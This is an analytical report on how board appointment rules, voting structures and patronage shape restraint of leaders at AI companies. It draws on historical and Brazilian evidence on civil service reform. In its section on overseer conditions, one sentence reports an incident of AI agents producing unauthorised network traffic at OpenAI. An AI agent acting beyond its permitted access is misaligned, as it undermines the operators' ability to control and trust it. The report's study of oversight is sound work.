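# Incentive designs that restrain executives and controlling parties in AI development

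## Who holds power in an AI company, and what restrains it

A handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, and inside each one a few people decide which models to train, when to release them and who may use them. Incentive designs are arrangements that give those people reasons not to abuse their position, and give others the motive and means to stop them if they try. They include rules about who appoints and dismisses whom, the voting rights of different shares, the terms of executives' pay, and protection for staff who object. Few of these arrangements began with AI. Governments have long used some on officials, and company lawyers have argued about the others for decades.

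The case for taking such restraints seriously in AI rests mostly on externalities, or harms to people who never agreed to bear them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argued in its 2023 governance account *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that AI may create larger externalities than anything before it, from national security risks to threats to humanity as a whole, and that laws and social norms have not caught up. If so, preventing these harms depends heavily, for now, on who can overrule whom inside the companies.

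### The chain of control

In an ordinary American corporation, shareholders elect a board of directors, which chooses, supervises and can dismiss the chief executive. The chief executive and other senior managers hire and direct the staff. Each group has direct power only over the next one down, so a shareholder who objects to the release of a model cannot order an engineer to halt it. The shareholder can vote for different directors, but they may not press the chief executive, who may not give way even if they do. The same limit applies to an unusual shareholder at Anthropic, an independent trust that the company has given control over most of its board seats. As NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, except through the directors.

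The same person or group often holds both appointment power (the right to choose who fills a post) and removal power (the right to dismiss), but the two can be separated. A director whom the chief executive helped choose but cannot remove is freer to dissent than one whom the chief executive can remove. The same is true of any overseer, meaning anyone whose role includes checking a leader, including directors, trustees, committee members, officials and some employees.

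Directors also have fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations to act for someone else's benefit. They owe a duty of care (to inform themselves and deliberate properly) and a duty of loyalty (not to put their own interests first). In a typical corporation these duties are owed to the shareholders, who try to enforce them through votes and lawsuits, according to the *Harvard Law Review* chapter *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*. But under the business judgment rule, courts do not second-guess a decision that directors made with care and without a conflict of interest. Fiduciary duties therefore restrain self-dealing much better than recklessness. Shareholders might not object to a dangerous release, and if they did sue, a board that had heard and discussed the safety evidence before approving it would probably have little to fear.

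Such suits are also becoming harder to bring. *Who Will Control AI?* (Renta, 2025), an article for the advocacy group Americans for Financial Reform, describes a 2025 change in Delaware law that makes it easier for insiders to escape scrutiny over conflicted transactions, and a Texas law that lets companies block suits by anyone without a very large shareholding. Renta opposes both changes.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public purpose written into its charter. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, converted its commercial operations into a PBC in October 2025, according to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026). *Amoral Drift* reports two reasons legal scholars doubt that this form adds much restraint. First,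 the Delaware statute gives members of the public no right to sue, and shareholders who sue still face the business judgment rule. Second, directors of an ordinary corporation who choose to consider the public already have much the same protection. Anthropic itself conceded in 2023 that PBC status lets directors weigh the public interest but doesn't make them accountable to the public. The form therefore gives directors more freedom to consider the public but little more incentive to do so. Both companies have added a mission guardian, a body without the ordinary profit motive that holds power over the company to protect its stated purpose. Anthropic's is the trust, and OpenAI's is a nonprofit foundation.

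Finally, votes need not match ownership, because a multi-class structure gives some shares more votes than others. Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026) lists about 2,196 million Class A shares and 342 million Class B shares in April 2026. Each Class A share carries one vote and each Class B share carries ten, so Class B makes up about 13.5% of the shares (342 out of 2,538 million) but about 61% of the votes (3,424 out of 5,620 million). Someone who owns most of such a class is a controlling party, meaning a person or group that can decide most shareholder votes or choose most directors, whatever share of the company they own.

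### Two problems with different remedies

The principal–agent problem, as economists call it, underlies much of this. One party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, who knows more and wants something slightly different. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes AI development as a set of nested principal–agent relationships. Society relies on governments, governments on AI companies, boards on executives, and users on developers. In each relationship, the better-informed party may have the stronger reason to continue development. A supervisor can help, but is also an agent, who may depend on the company for information and access and whose performance outsiders can hardly judge.

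The textbook version of the problem is an executive whom the owners fail to control. When thousands of shareholders each own a small part of a company, none has much reason to study it, and the chief executive may come to shape the board, whose job is to supervise executives. The usual remedies strengthen the board and the shareholders through better disclosure, easier shareholder voting, executive pay that depends on results, and independent directors, who are not employed by the company and have no material business ties to it.

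None of that does much when the leader also controls the shareholder vote. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, controls most of the company's votes, so he decides who is elected to its board. Meta's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) describes a board that looks well ordered by the usual standards. All its directors face election every year, and a majority are independent, although stock exchange rules exempt Meta from that requirement because of Zuckerberg's control. Giving Meta's shareholders more power would mostly give him more power. Restraining a controlling party calls for different remedies, such as a limit on the extra votes, board seats that somebody else fills, or a regulator outside the company.

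Both problems can occur in one company. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent Alphabet, has less than 1% of Alphabet's votes. Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) lists the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin as holding 27.4% and 25.3% as of April. If they vote together, Page and Brin can outvote all other shareholders and replace the board that Pichai answers to. At SpaceX, the rocket company that acquired Elon Musk's AI developer xAI in February 2026, Musk both manages and controls the company. He is founder, chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026) estimated that he would hold about 83.6% of the votes after the company's June share offering, and he can remove the directors he elects.

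Weakening shareholders does not by itself make a company safe. *Amoral Drift* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic shielded their boards from shareholders but not from "superstakeholders", its term for employees who hold equity and large technology firms that supply money and computing power. Both groups also profit from growth and are hard for an AI company to replace. The argument seems right about suppliers. Employees are a harder case, because those whose shares gain from a hasty release are often also the first to see what is wrong with it.

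### What counts as overreach

Overreach here means that a leader uses control of the company in a way that violates the rules or purpose under which they hold it, or uses it for private gain while putting other people at serious risk.

- A chief executive releases a model against safety advice. Rejecting advice is not always overreach. At OpenAI, Stokel-Walker notes, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or a delegate then makes the decision. It becomes overreach when the leader buries the advice, or goes ahead for commercial gain at a level of risk that the company's own rules forbid.
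- A leader misleads the board. OpenAI's directors made a charge of this sort when they dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, writing that he had not been "consistently candid" with them.
- A leader removes critics: dismisses the researcher who wrote the warning, say, or eases out the director who asked about it. This can be perfectly lawful, because hiring and firing are what executives do. Its worst effect is on the next person who considers speaking up.
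- A leader uses the company's AI for private power. A founder might, for instance, order staff to set aside a copy of an unreleased model with its restrictions removed, and turn it on business rivals, regulators or an election campaign.

Private use of a model is much harder to notice than a release, which is public on the day it happens. Private use might involve half a dozen people and leave no trace that a director would come across.

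### When an overseer acts and a leader holds back

A simple calculation helps show which checks ought to work. It was made up for this report rather than taken from the literature, and its numbers are illustrative.

Suppose an overseer discovers overreach and considers opposing it. Let *s* be the chance that the attempt succeeds, *b* the benefit to the overseer if it does, and *c* the personal cost of trying, such as a lost job, forfeited shares or a name as a troublemaker. The benefit can be wholly moral; the satisfaction of having prevented a disaster counts. The overseer pays *c* win or lose but receives *b* only on success, and so has reason to act if

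*s · b > c*

The leader makes a similar calculation. Let *q* be the chance that someone in a position to act detects the overreach, *L* the leader's loss if that person stops it, and *G* the leader's gain from getting away with it. Provided that the overseer who finds out does act, overreach is a bad bet for the leader if

*q · s · L > G*

If *q* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.2, the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.2 × *L*, or a tenth of *L*. A leader with $1 billion to lose would hold back only from overreach worth less than $100 million to them, even though half of all overreach in the company is discovered, which most people would call close supervision.

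The leader faces even less restraint if the overseer decides not to act. Suppose the overseer values success at 100 and would lose 30 by trying. If *s* is 0.2, the expected benefit is only 20, so the overseer does nothing and the leader's expected loss is zero instead of a tenth of *L*. Perfect detection would not change this, because the overseer would still expect to lose more than they gain. If *s* rises to 0.4, the expected benefit is 40, so the overseer acts and the leader's expected loss becomes a fifth of *L*. The chance of success affects both the overseer's decision and the leader's expected loss, which is a reason to be wary of reforms that offer only transparency. That chance also depends on what other people do. A company can replace one engineer who refuses to work on a release, but probably not several hundred, so each engineer's estimate of *s* is partly a guess about whether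 others will refuse.

The model is crude in two ways. It assumes a calculating leader, but a founder convinced that the world will be better off if their company wins may put *G* so high that no realistic *L* matches it. It also leaves out mistakes by overseers, even though any check strong enough to stop overreach will sometimes stop a sound decision.

Still, the formulas imply that a working check must meet four conditions. The first is information. Someone the leader does not control must find out about a problem soon enough to matter. This can fail even when no executive conceals anything. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an incident at OpenAI, where engineers noticed unauthorised network traffic from AI agents in May 2026, but the company understood what it meant only after an audit in July.

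An overseer's motive to act depends on how *s · b* compares with *c*. Overseers with ample powers may still not use them. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator. It voiced concerns about the bank Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023. Motive is weaker still when an overseer depends on the leader's goodwill, as an auditor does when its largest client is the company it audits.

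Power here means a real chance of imposing a loss large enough for the leader to care about. A legal right is only part of it. OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but he was back four days later under pressure from staff and investors.

Durability means that the leader cannot remove the check. The formulas have no symbol for it because it concerns whether the other quantities stay fixed. A leader who can replace the overseer, cut the budget or rewrite the rules will do that first, so *s* will be close to zero by the time the leader overreaches. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose testing any supervisor by asking who can fire them and who pays their pension.

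Their list of conditions is authority, information, independence and accountability, with time as a constraint on all of them. It overlaps heavily with the one used here. Their independence condition falls partly under motive and partly under durability. Time falls under both information and power, since a success after an irreversible release comes too late.

### Who chooses the board

Because durability matters, the first thing to find out about an AI company is who chooses its directors and whether the chief executive has a say in the choice. At OpenAI, the foundation appoints all the directors of the commercial company through special rights that only it holds, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. At Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026, the trust chooses four of the seven directors, and the founders choose the other three through a special share that a majority of them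 controls, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. At the other three companies, both answers depend on who holds the shares.

| Company | Who chooses the board (December 2026) | The chief executive's part in the choice | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints every director | Altman sits on the foundation's board | OpenAI |
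| Anthropic | The trust elects four of seven directors; the seven founders decide the other three | Amodei has one of the seven founders' votes | Stokel-Walker; The Straits Times |
| Google (Alphabet) | Shareholders, among whom Page and Brin together hold 52.7% of votes | Pichai holds under 1% of votes | Alphabet |
| Meta | Shareholders, among whom Zuckerberg holds a majority of votes | Zuckerberg decides | Meta |
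| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | Shareholders, among whom Musk holds over four-fifths of votes | Musk decides | SpaceX |

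## How patronage makes officials loyal to leaders

Choosing a company's directors determines only who sits at the top. Most of the people who might notice overreach work further down, in posts that the chief executive fills personally or through other managers. Political scientists use the term patronage for a similar practice in government, where leaders fill posts at their own discretion, usually in return for loyalty or political support. In a spoils system, which is patronage on a large scale, an incoming government replaces officials with its own supporters. Xu (2017), in *The Costs of Patronage*, counted more than 8,000 senior posts in the American federal government that the president can still fill through patronage.

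### How a post buys loyalty

If a chief executive can choose and dismiss the company's head of safety, their influence over the role starts with the hiring decision. When several candidates are well qualified, the executive can choose a friend or someone who already thinks safety reviews take too long. That person does not need to be told to be lenient, and an outsider would struggle to prove why the executive chose them.

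A new head of safety may be loyal to the executive who appointed them partly out of gratitude. Fear of dismissal probably matters more and lasts longer, because the executive can renew the threat at any time. Even a successful challenge to the executive is risky, because an appointee known as the executive's ally may lose their job when the executive does.

Patronage raises *c*, the personal cost in the overseer's calculation (*s · b > c*). The overseer in the earlier example, who valued success at 100 and would lose 30 by trying, had reason to act at a 0.4 chance of success. Suppose the overseer also holds a post worth another 50 that depends on the leader. The leader will dismiss them if the challenge fails, and the next leader will dismiss them if it succeeds. The cost is now 80 either way, so the overseer, who still values success at 100, stays quiet unless the chance of success is above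 0.8.

People whom the executive never appointed then start to hold back bad news too. A researcher with a worrying test result, for example, reports it to the head of safety, who has to decide how to word it for the chief executive. If people who reported bad news in the past lost influence, the head of safety will soften the wording, and the researcher will learn to soften it before reporting it. Even if nobody lies, the board and the chief executive learn less than they need to from these reports, and the chief executive may make a reckless decision in good faith.

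### The same power in other hands

Leaders are just as dependent on anyone who can replace them. A chief executive whom the board can dismiss has the same reasons to please the board as the head of safety has to please the chief executive. Britain's Colonial Office, which oversaw colonial governors, relied on this dependence because it was too far away to supervise their daily work and got most of its information from them. Xu quotes the historian Banton's summary that ministers were left with sending a good governor and, as a check, dismissing him.

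The American founders worried about one person holding too much power over patronage. In *Federalist 51*, one of the essays written in 1787–88 to urge New Yorkers to ratify the new constitution, Madison argued that each branch of government needs a will of its own, and that its members should therefore have "as little agency as possible" in appointing the members of the others. He also thought that if the legislature could cut judges' salaries, their independence in everything else would be nominal. Officeholders needed both the constitutional means to resist encroachment and personal motives for doing so. As Madison put it, "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." On this view, a check works because officeholders lose standing when somebody else takes over their powers, so they don't have to be unusually virtuous to resist.

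Madison made an exception for judges, whom he thought other branches could safely choose because judges hold office permanently and soon stop feeling dependent on whoever appointed them. If that is right, removal power does more lasting damage to independence than appointment power. A chief executive's old friend on an oversight committee may come to act independently if the chief executive cannot remove them.

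Under the US constitution, the president nominates senior officials and the Senate must consent. In *Federalist 76* (1788), Alexander Hamilton accepted that the Senate would nearly always agree. Senators would refuse only for strong reasons, because they could not be sure of liking the next nominee any better, and a rejection would stigmatise the candidate and reflect badly on the president. Hamilton still expected the need for consent to have "a powerful, though in general a silent operation". A president who knows that senators will examine a nominee has reason not to put forward a crony.

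The number of times a veto is used therefore doesn't show how well it works. A board that has never refused a chief executive's candidate may have deterred all the bad ones or may approve anyone, and its voting record would look the same either way. A veto is also weaker than a right to choose, because the president can still pick the most loyal person the Senate would tolerate. Requiring consent is therefore better at keeping out unfit candidates than capable loyalists.

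In *The Federalist Papers No. 77*, Hamilton expected that the Senate's consent would be required for dismissals as well as appointments, so that a new president could not remove officials who had proved themselves. Instead, presidents came to dismiss senior executive officials on their own authority, and during the nineteenth century the parties built a spoils system, which the Pendleton Act of 1883 began to dismantle.

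### Why a threatened ruler picks a weaker adviser

Leaders often have to accept less able officials to get loyal ones. "Dictators and Their Viziers", by Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, explains why. Gehlbach, a political scientist working on a successor to it, describes it as the first model of the loyalty–competence trade-off in autocracies. (A vizier was a chief minister in Muslim monarchies.) In the model, a ruler chooses an adviser, and an enemy may later offer that adviser a reward for helping to overthrow the ruler. An able adviser's judgement is useful to the ruler, but it also lets the adviser tell a strong enemy from a weak one and so know when betrayal is worthwhile. A less able adviser cannot tell, and a wrong guess may be fatal, so staying loyal is safer.

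In an invented example, half of all enemies are strong and the rest are weak, and a plot succeeds only if the enemy is strong and the adviser helps. An adviser who joins a successful plot gains 60, and one who joins a failed plot loses 100. The able adviser can tell which enemies are strong and joins only those. The less able adviser can't tell, so joining any plot has an expected value of 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 100 = −20, and he refuses every offer.

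The ruler gets work worth 100 from the able adviser and 70 from the less able one, and loses 200 if overthrown. Half of plots succeed with the able adviser, and none succeed with the less able one. With the able adviser, the ruler can therefore expect 100 minus 100 times the chance of a plot.

| Chance of a plot | Ruler's expected value, able adviser | Ruler's expected value, less able adviser | Ruler's better choice |
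|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 70 | Able adviser |
| 30% | 70 | 70 | No difference |
| 50% | 50 | 70 | Less able adviser |

Rulers hire talented advisers when they are secure but mediocre ones when they are threatened. At a 50% risk, the weaker adviser is the better choice for the ruler, though probably not for the country.

Higher stakes have the same effect as a higher threat. If overthrow costs the ruler 400 instead of 200, the chance of a plot at which the ruler is indifferent falls from 30% to 15%. In a later model, Egorov and Sonin argue that this can become a trap. Repression makes overthrow less likely but gives the ruler more to lose, so the ruler cares even more about loyalty and less about competence. They connect this with disasters such as Mao's Great Leap Forward, in which better-informed subordinates could not prevent the decision.

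The result also depends on how harshly the ruler punishes failure. If the adviser loses only 40 by joining a failed plot, the coin toss is worth 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 40 = 10, and the less able adviser accepts every offer. Choosing the less able adviser then gains the ruler no loyalty, so the ruler may as well choose the able one. An executive who backs a failed boardroom revolt loses a job, perhaps some shares, and seldom much more. By this logic, company leaders have less reason than dictators to surround themselves with less able people.

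The same trade-off between loyalty and competence can also arise without executions. Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, models how subordinates' loyalty depends on what they could expect under another ruler. Those with poor prospects elsewhere have a strong reason to keep the current ruler in power. Talented people usually have better prospects, so a leader who wants loyalty may look for it among those who could not easily find as good a job.

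In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), Sonin himself called the original a "toy model" that gives a rough idea of how things work but is often impractical for precise forecasts. The model is also about treachery, and most of the overseers who matter in an AI company are not plotting to take it over. That difference may matter little to a leader with something to hide. A finance chief who would take evidence of wrongdoing to the board is as much of a threat to such a leader as one who wants the top job, so the leader has reason to avoid both.

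### Colonial governors and their ministers

Xu's study of the Colonial Office covers all 456 governors of 70 colonies between 1854 and 1966. Until 1930 the Secretary of State for the Colonies, a minister in London, had full discretion over who governed each colony. Xu classed a governor as connected to the minister if the two shared ancestors, both belonged to the aristocracy, or had attended the same elite school or university.

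Xu compared each governor with himself under different ministers. Governors served fixed six-year terms while ministers lasted only about three years on average, so the same governor could be a stranger to one minister and a relative of the next. Comparing connected governors with the rest would have proved little, because aristocrats might differ from other governors in many ways.

Colonial governors earned 10% more when they were connected to the minister. Salaries were fixed for each colony, so the gain came from postings to better-paid colonies, which were usually larger and closer to London. The same governor in the same colony also raised 4% less revenue a year while connected than while unconnected. Most of the shortfall was in customs duties, and *The costs of public sector patronage*, Xu's summary of the work in Microeconomic Insights, attributes it mainly to tax exemptions for the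 settler elite. Connected governors also invested less, received fewer public honours and presided over more reported unrest.

In 1930 the Warren Fisher reform put appointments under an independent civil service board. The gaps in salary and performance between connected and unconnected governors then disappeared. The minister had less power to favor connected governors, even though they still had cousins and former schoolmates in the ministry.

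This evidence is relevant to restraint because the governor held power locally, much like a chief executive, and the minister was the overseer. When the two were socially close, the governor had less to fear from poor results and gave more away to the local elite. The nearest equivalent in a company would be a board full of the chief executive's friends.

The result calls for caution because the reform happened only once, and the Depression began at almost the same time. The Depression could explain the result only if it affected connected and unconnected governors differently. Revenue is also an odd measure of good government in a colony, since it was what the Colonial Office wanted, and the people who paid the taxes may have judged the governors differently.

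### Party supporters in Brazil's town halls

Brazil provides a modern and much larger test. About 70% of public jobs there were filled by competitive examination between 1997 and 2014, and people hired this way gain tenure after three years. Mayors have discretion over much of the rest, including managerial posts and temporary jobs. In *Patronage and Selection in Public Sector Organizations*, Colonnelli, Prem and Teso (2020) matched employment records for the whole public sector with a list of about two million party supporters, all council candidates or campaign donors. They then compared supporters of the winner and the runner-up in very close mayoral races. Luck largely decides such races, so the two groups should be much alike apart from the result.

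Of those who had backed the runner-up, 22.5% held a public job. The share was 10.5 percentage points, or 47%, higher among those who had backed the winner. In a VoxEU article, the same economists put the gap after an election at 12.4 points for candidates and 6.7 points for donors.

Among a mayor's supporters, candidates who had brought in more votes and donors who had given more money were more likely to get jobs. Shared beliefs do not seem to explain the hiring, because people who had recently switched parties did about as well as long-standing loyalists, and supporters gained nothing in neighbouring towns that their party also ran. Mayors might also know which of their supporters are good at the work, but then the good ones should have kept their jobs under the next mayor. Instead, supporters lost their jobs as soon as the party lost power, so they needed their patron to stay in office,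 as described earlier.

Colonnelli and colleagues also found that the least competent supporters benefited most from their connections. This held for all three of their measures of competence: education relative to the demands of the job, previous earnings in the private sector, and the part of those earnings that age, occupation and similar facts could not explain. The finding may not extend to every kind of supporter. Colonnelli and colleagues note that Brollo, Forquesato and Gozzi, who studied ordinary registered party members, found a similar rise in hiring but no significant sign that the less able gained more.

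*Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, 2018) examines the effect of political hiring on schools, again using close mayoral elections, this time from 2008 and 2012. Politicians chose about 60% of the headmasters in municipal schools. Where a new party narrowly took over, the share of headmasters replaced within a year rose by 28 percentage points and the share of teachers by 11. Pupils' test scores were 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower, a loss roughly a third the size of the gains from some of the most successful education reforms.

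Schools outside the mayor's control in the same towns saw no such changes, so a local cause such as a recession is unlikely to explain the drop. Education spending did not fall, and the effect was the same whether the incoming party was on the left or the right. The new headmasters had less experience and the new teachers less education, but these differences were too small to explain the whole decline. Akhtari and colleagues think the upheaval itself did much of the harm, by interrupting teacher training and breaking up working relationships. Gallegos (2023), in *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services*, reproduced their main results with only minor computational differences.

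The school results also suggest that patronage can protect a leader even if the appointees do nothing. Voters removed the mayor, as elections are meant to allow, but children learned less as a result. If many officials lose their posts when a leader falls, removing even a bad leader does harm, and those with the power to do it may hesitate.

### When dependence on a politician helps

The best opposing evidence comes from the same country and the same kind of school. In *How Patronage Delivers*, Toral (2023) argues that political appointment changes how officials work as well as who gets hired. Mayors trust their appointees more, can contact them easily, and can reward or sack them. Appointees can get help from the town hall when their school needs it.

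Toral reports two main tests. In the first, appointed school directors became less effective at raising pupils' learning when they lost their political connections. If connections merely allowed directors to be lazy, losing them should have done no harm. The second compared appointed directors whose schools just met a learning target with those whose schools just missed it. Those who met it were less likely to be replaced, so politicians evidently paid some attention to results. Surveys of officials and politicians supported the explanation, with appointees reporting more contact with politicians and greater trust in them than other officials did.

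Toral's and Xu's findings can both be right because a Brazilian mayor can visit the school and read its test scores, whereas a minister in London depended on the governor's own reports. Dependence on a patron seems to improve work when the patron wants good work and can check it. Toral adds in *How can bureaucracies overcome political challenges* that the advantages of patronage are greatest where coordination is difficult and professional norms are weak. The findings are also consistent with those of Akhtari and colleagues, since an appointee may do well while the patron is in office and the school may still suffer when the patron leaves.

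Toral's results still point to the same worry about restraint as the rest of the evidence. Toral says the ties that make appointees responsive to a mayor who wants better schools make them equally responsive to one who wants to steal. Officials who reliably do what the leader wants are useful in most jobs but ill-suited to one that exists to check the leader.

Toral also warns that leaders adapt to rules against patronage. Brazilian law freezes hiring around elections, so mayors hire shortly before the freeze begins. In *The political logics of patronage*, Toral identifies five ways politicians use government jobs, including rewarding supporters, holding coalitions together and limiting what an opponent can do, so a rule aimed at one use may not affect the others. Audits have had mixed results. León and Santos (2024), in *Political Accountability and Bureaucratic Selection*, found that random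 audits of Brazilian municipalities reduced patronage and improved the quality of the people hired. But Toral found that when mayors had lost an election and were about to leave office, health services declined, sometimes more so in towns that had been audited.

### What carries over to a company

Company leaders usually have more discretion over jobs than a Brazilian mayor does. A chief executive can hire a preferred candidate without an examination, and most American employers can dismiss staff without giving a reason. The process by which leaders choose staff who then stay silent therefore applies at least as well in a company as in a town hall.

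Companies should leave most hiring to their executives. Toral's evidence suggests that a leader needs people who will carry out decisions, and most employees have no role in checking anyone. The case for moving the power elsewhere is strong only for overseers. A board could, for instance, choose the head of safety itself and require its own consent for a dismissal, as Hamilton expected the Senate's consent to be required. That helps only if the directors are actually independent of the chief executive, which is doubtful if many of them joined the board after the chief executive took office.

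These studies measure revenue, test scores and who gets hired, but none records whether an official refused or reported an improper order. More Brazilian data of this kind would not fill that gap. The inference that patronage appointees restrain leaders less because they perform worse therefore rests on the proposed mechanism, not on direct evidence. Good performance does not guarantee restraint, since an excellent engineer may also be an obedient one. Xu's study of governors comes closest to a direct test, because the minister's laxity was part of the problem there.

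Firms also differ from governments in how often people leave and how they are paid. In a note for the Society for Institutional and Organizational Economics (SIOE), Xu points out that few people leave public organisations and that these organisations lack performance pay, and suggests that both facts may make connections matter more there than in firms. A good AI researcher risks less by objecting than a colonial governor did, because the researcher has several possible employers and the governor had only one. In Zakharov's terms, such researchers are hard to make loyal through fear.

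Pay may have some of the same effect as patronage. Staff who hold shares may go along with a hasty release even if they owe the chief executive no favours. And when a lone critic leaves for a rival, the leader can replace them with someone more agreeable.

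## Whether protected public careers produce restraint

Civil service reform is the standard remedy for patronage. In its full form, it takes hiring, dismissal and promotion out of political leaders' control. Officials enter by competitive examination, managers can dismiss them only for a stated cause such as misconduct, and promotion depends on rules or on senior colleagues. Officials with these protections do not owe their jobs to the leader and risk much less by opposing the leader, so *c*, the personal cost of acting as an overseer, falls. But the protections make it easier to resist any order, whether it is corrupt or sensible.

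### Why American politicians gave up posts

The American federal workforce grew from under 5,000 people in 1816 to more than 100,000 by the early 1880s, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Celebrating 143 years of the merit-based civil service*. Politicians chose nearly all of these workers. A congressman introduced the first reform bill in 1865, but no reform bill passed for years.

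Two events changed that. In July 1881 a disappointed office-seeker shot President James Garfield, who died that September, and in 1882 the Democrats won the House of Representatives. *Civil Service Exams and Organizational Performance* (Moreira and Pérez, 2021) explains that the Republicans now feared losing the presidency in 1884 and hoped reform would protect their officeholders from dismissal. They therefore backed a bill by Democratic senator George Pendleton, which President Chester Arthur signed into law as the Pendleton Act in January 1883.

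The assassination put reform on the agenda, but some of the votes came from a party that expected its opponents to control the jobs next. Benjamin Harrison was in a similar position in 1893, when he extended the Act to post offices in 556 more cities after losing re-election. A founder who controls most of a company's votes does not expect to lose office, so they have less reason to restrict a successor.

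The 1883 Act at first covered only about 14,000 of 133,000 federal employees, according to Government Executive (2022). Managers had to fill the covered posts from among the top four scorers in an open examination, and could not dismiss anyone for refusing to give money or political work to a party. Moreira and Pérez point out that a new administration could otherwise still dismiss employees as it chose, and that dismissal did not require just cause until 1912. The Civil Service Commission's own 1883 report supports this narrower reading of the Act, although other researchers describe it as a ban on arbitrary dismissal.

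Even so, political dismissals fell, because a manager who sacked a clerk could no longer give the job to a friend and so lost most of the reason to do it. Limiting a leader's power to appoint people can therefore protect staff from dismissal even when the leader keeps the legal right to dismiss them.

### Post offices and customs houses

The Act reached different post offices at different times, so researchers can compare them. It first applied to offices with at least 50 employees, in 23 cities, and then to the hundreds of offices that Harrison added. Aneja and Xu (2023), in *Strengthening State Capacity*, collected records of misrouted mail for 2,319 cities between 1879 and 1901. They compared the change in errors in newly covered cities with the change over the same years in cities not yet covered. Clerks in a separate branch, the Railway Mail Service, recorded the errors, so a post office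 could not understate its own.

Delivery errors fell by 15–20% in the covered cities relative to the others. The pattern was similar after 1883 and after 1893, so another event in either year is unlikely to explain it. Each carrier also handled 8–10% more mail.

Postal staff stayed longer once their office came under the Act. In a typical year 18% of them left, and coverage cut that by about 5 percentage points, mostly in presidential election years, when the fall in errors was also largest. Xu said in the American Economic Association's *Building better bureaucracy* (2024) that clerks and carriers had been losing their jobs with every election. Better recruits do not seem to explain the fall in errors. Five years after an office came under the Act, half of its staff on average were still patronage appointees, who also stayed longer, and the new recruits looked much like the old ones on the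 crude measures available, such as literacy.

That is good evidence that secure careers improve routine work, but handling mail more accurately is not restraint. Aneja and Xu's findings on local newspapers come closer to showing restraint. Many of these papers depended on party money and party readers, and the number of partisan papers fell by about 9% in covered cities. If the Act caused this, it did so by leaving local party bosses with fewer jobs to hand out, without requiring any official to stand up to them. Aneja and Xu call the finding suggestive, and they have newspaper data for only one election before the reform.

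The results were weaker in customs houses. An 1877 commission had blamed patronage staff at the port of New York for errors and fraud that cost up to 40% of revenue a year. Moreira and Pérez compared the 11 customs districts large enough to come under the Act with smaller ones, from 1874 to 1893. In the larger districts, recruits to posts that required an exam were 9 percentage points more likely to have had a professional occupation, and staff turnover over two years fell by about a quarter. But they found no evidence that these districts collected more revenue per dollar spent.

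Managers avoided the examinations, which applied only to jobs paying at least $900 a year. Before the reform, fewer than 15% of staff in the covered districts held jobs of the kind the Act would exempt. Afterwards that share rose by 18 percentage points, almost entirely through jobs below the salary line. At Burlington, Vermont, the number of posts requiring an examination fell from 21 to three under one politically appointed chief, because managers could lower a salary or change a job title. The Act also let the chiefs, known as collectors of customs, still be chosen through patronage.

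Post offices offered no such escape because the Act covered every clerk and carrier in an office, which probably explains part of the difference. The outcomes also differ, since misrouted letters depend directly on how well clerks know their work, while customs revenue also depends on trade. The two studies may not conflict, however. With only 11 reformed districts, Moreira and Pérez could not rule out a rise in revenue of up to 21%, and Aneja and Xu note that their estimate falls within the range the customs data allow. The customs figures rule out anything close to the recovery that reformers had hoped for.

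The workaround is the most useful finding for a company, because a chief executive who cannot interfere with the safety team can set up a second team under another name, staff it with allies and let it approve releases. Protecting the release decision is therefore safer than protecting a list of job titles. A company could, for instance, require one named officer's signature before any release.

### Separate careers and secure careers

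In *Organizing Leviathan*, the political scientists Dahlström and Lapuente think that reformers rely too much on legal protection. They argue that power is easiest to abuse when everyone at the top has the same interests, because nobody gains by objecting. Two groups with different interests who have to work together will watch each other. Interests are hard to observe, but careers are a fair guide to them, since most people care about their own careers.

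Politicians rise by pleasing voters and their party, while officials hired on merit rise through their standing with professional colleagues. An official who helps a minister steal risks that standing and gains little from the minister's re-election, and a minister who exposes a corrupt official may win votes. Each group can therefore gain from exposing the other. If the party decides both careers, a scandal damages everyone's prospects, so both groups have reason to stay silent. Separating the careers would thus raise *b*, the overseer's benefit from success, as well as lowering *c*.

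Dahlström and Lapuente's main illustration comes from Spain, where firms belonging to the businessman Francisco Correa won contracts from authorities run by the Popular Party. Many of the contracts were split into pieces just under €12,000, the threshold for a mandatory public tender. In July 2006 Correa's staff spent two days visiting eight departments of Madrid's regional government to hurry up payments, and they took notes. Some officials could plainly see that the bills had been split. They said they had to talk to their bosses, sent the visitors to another department or stopped answering the phone. None of them told an auditor, a prosecutor or a newspaper, though many of the officials Correa's staff approached had tenure.

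Ana Garrido, a municipal employee, did expose the network. She told the Spanish parliament in 2016 that she had been promised a bright future if she cooperated, and that after she refused, a superior admitted having orders to "make your life impossible". She left her job, could not resume her public-sector career and ended up selling handmade bracelets.

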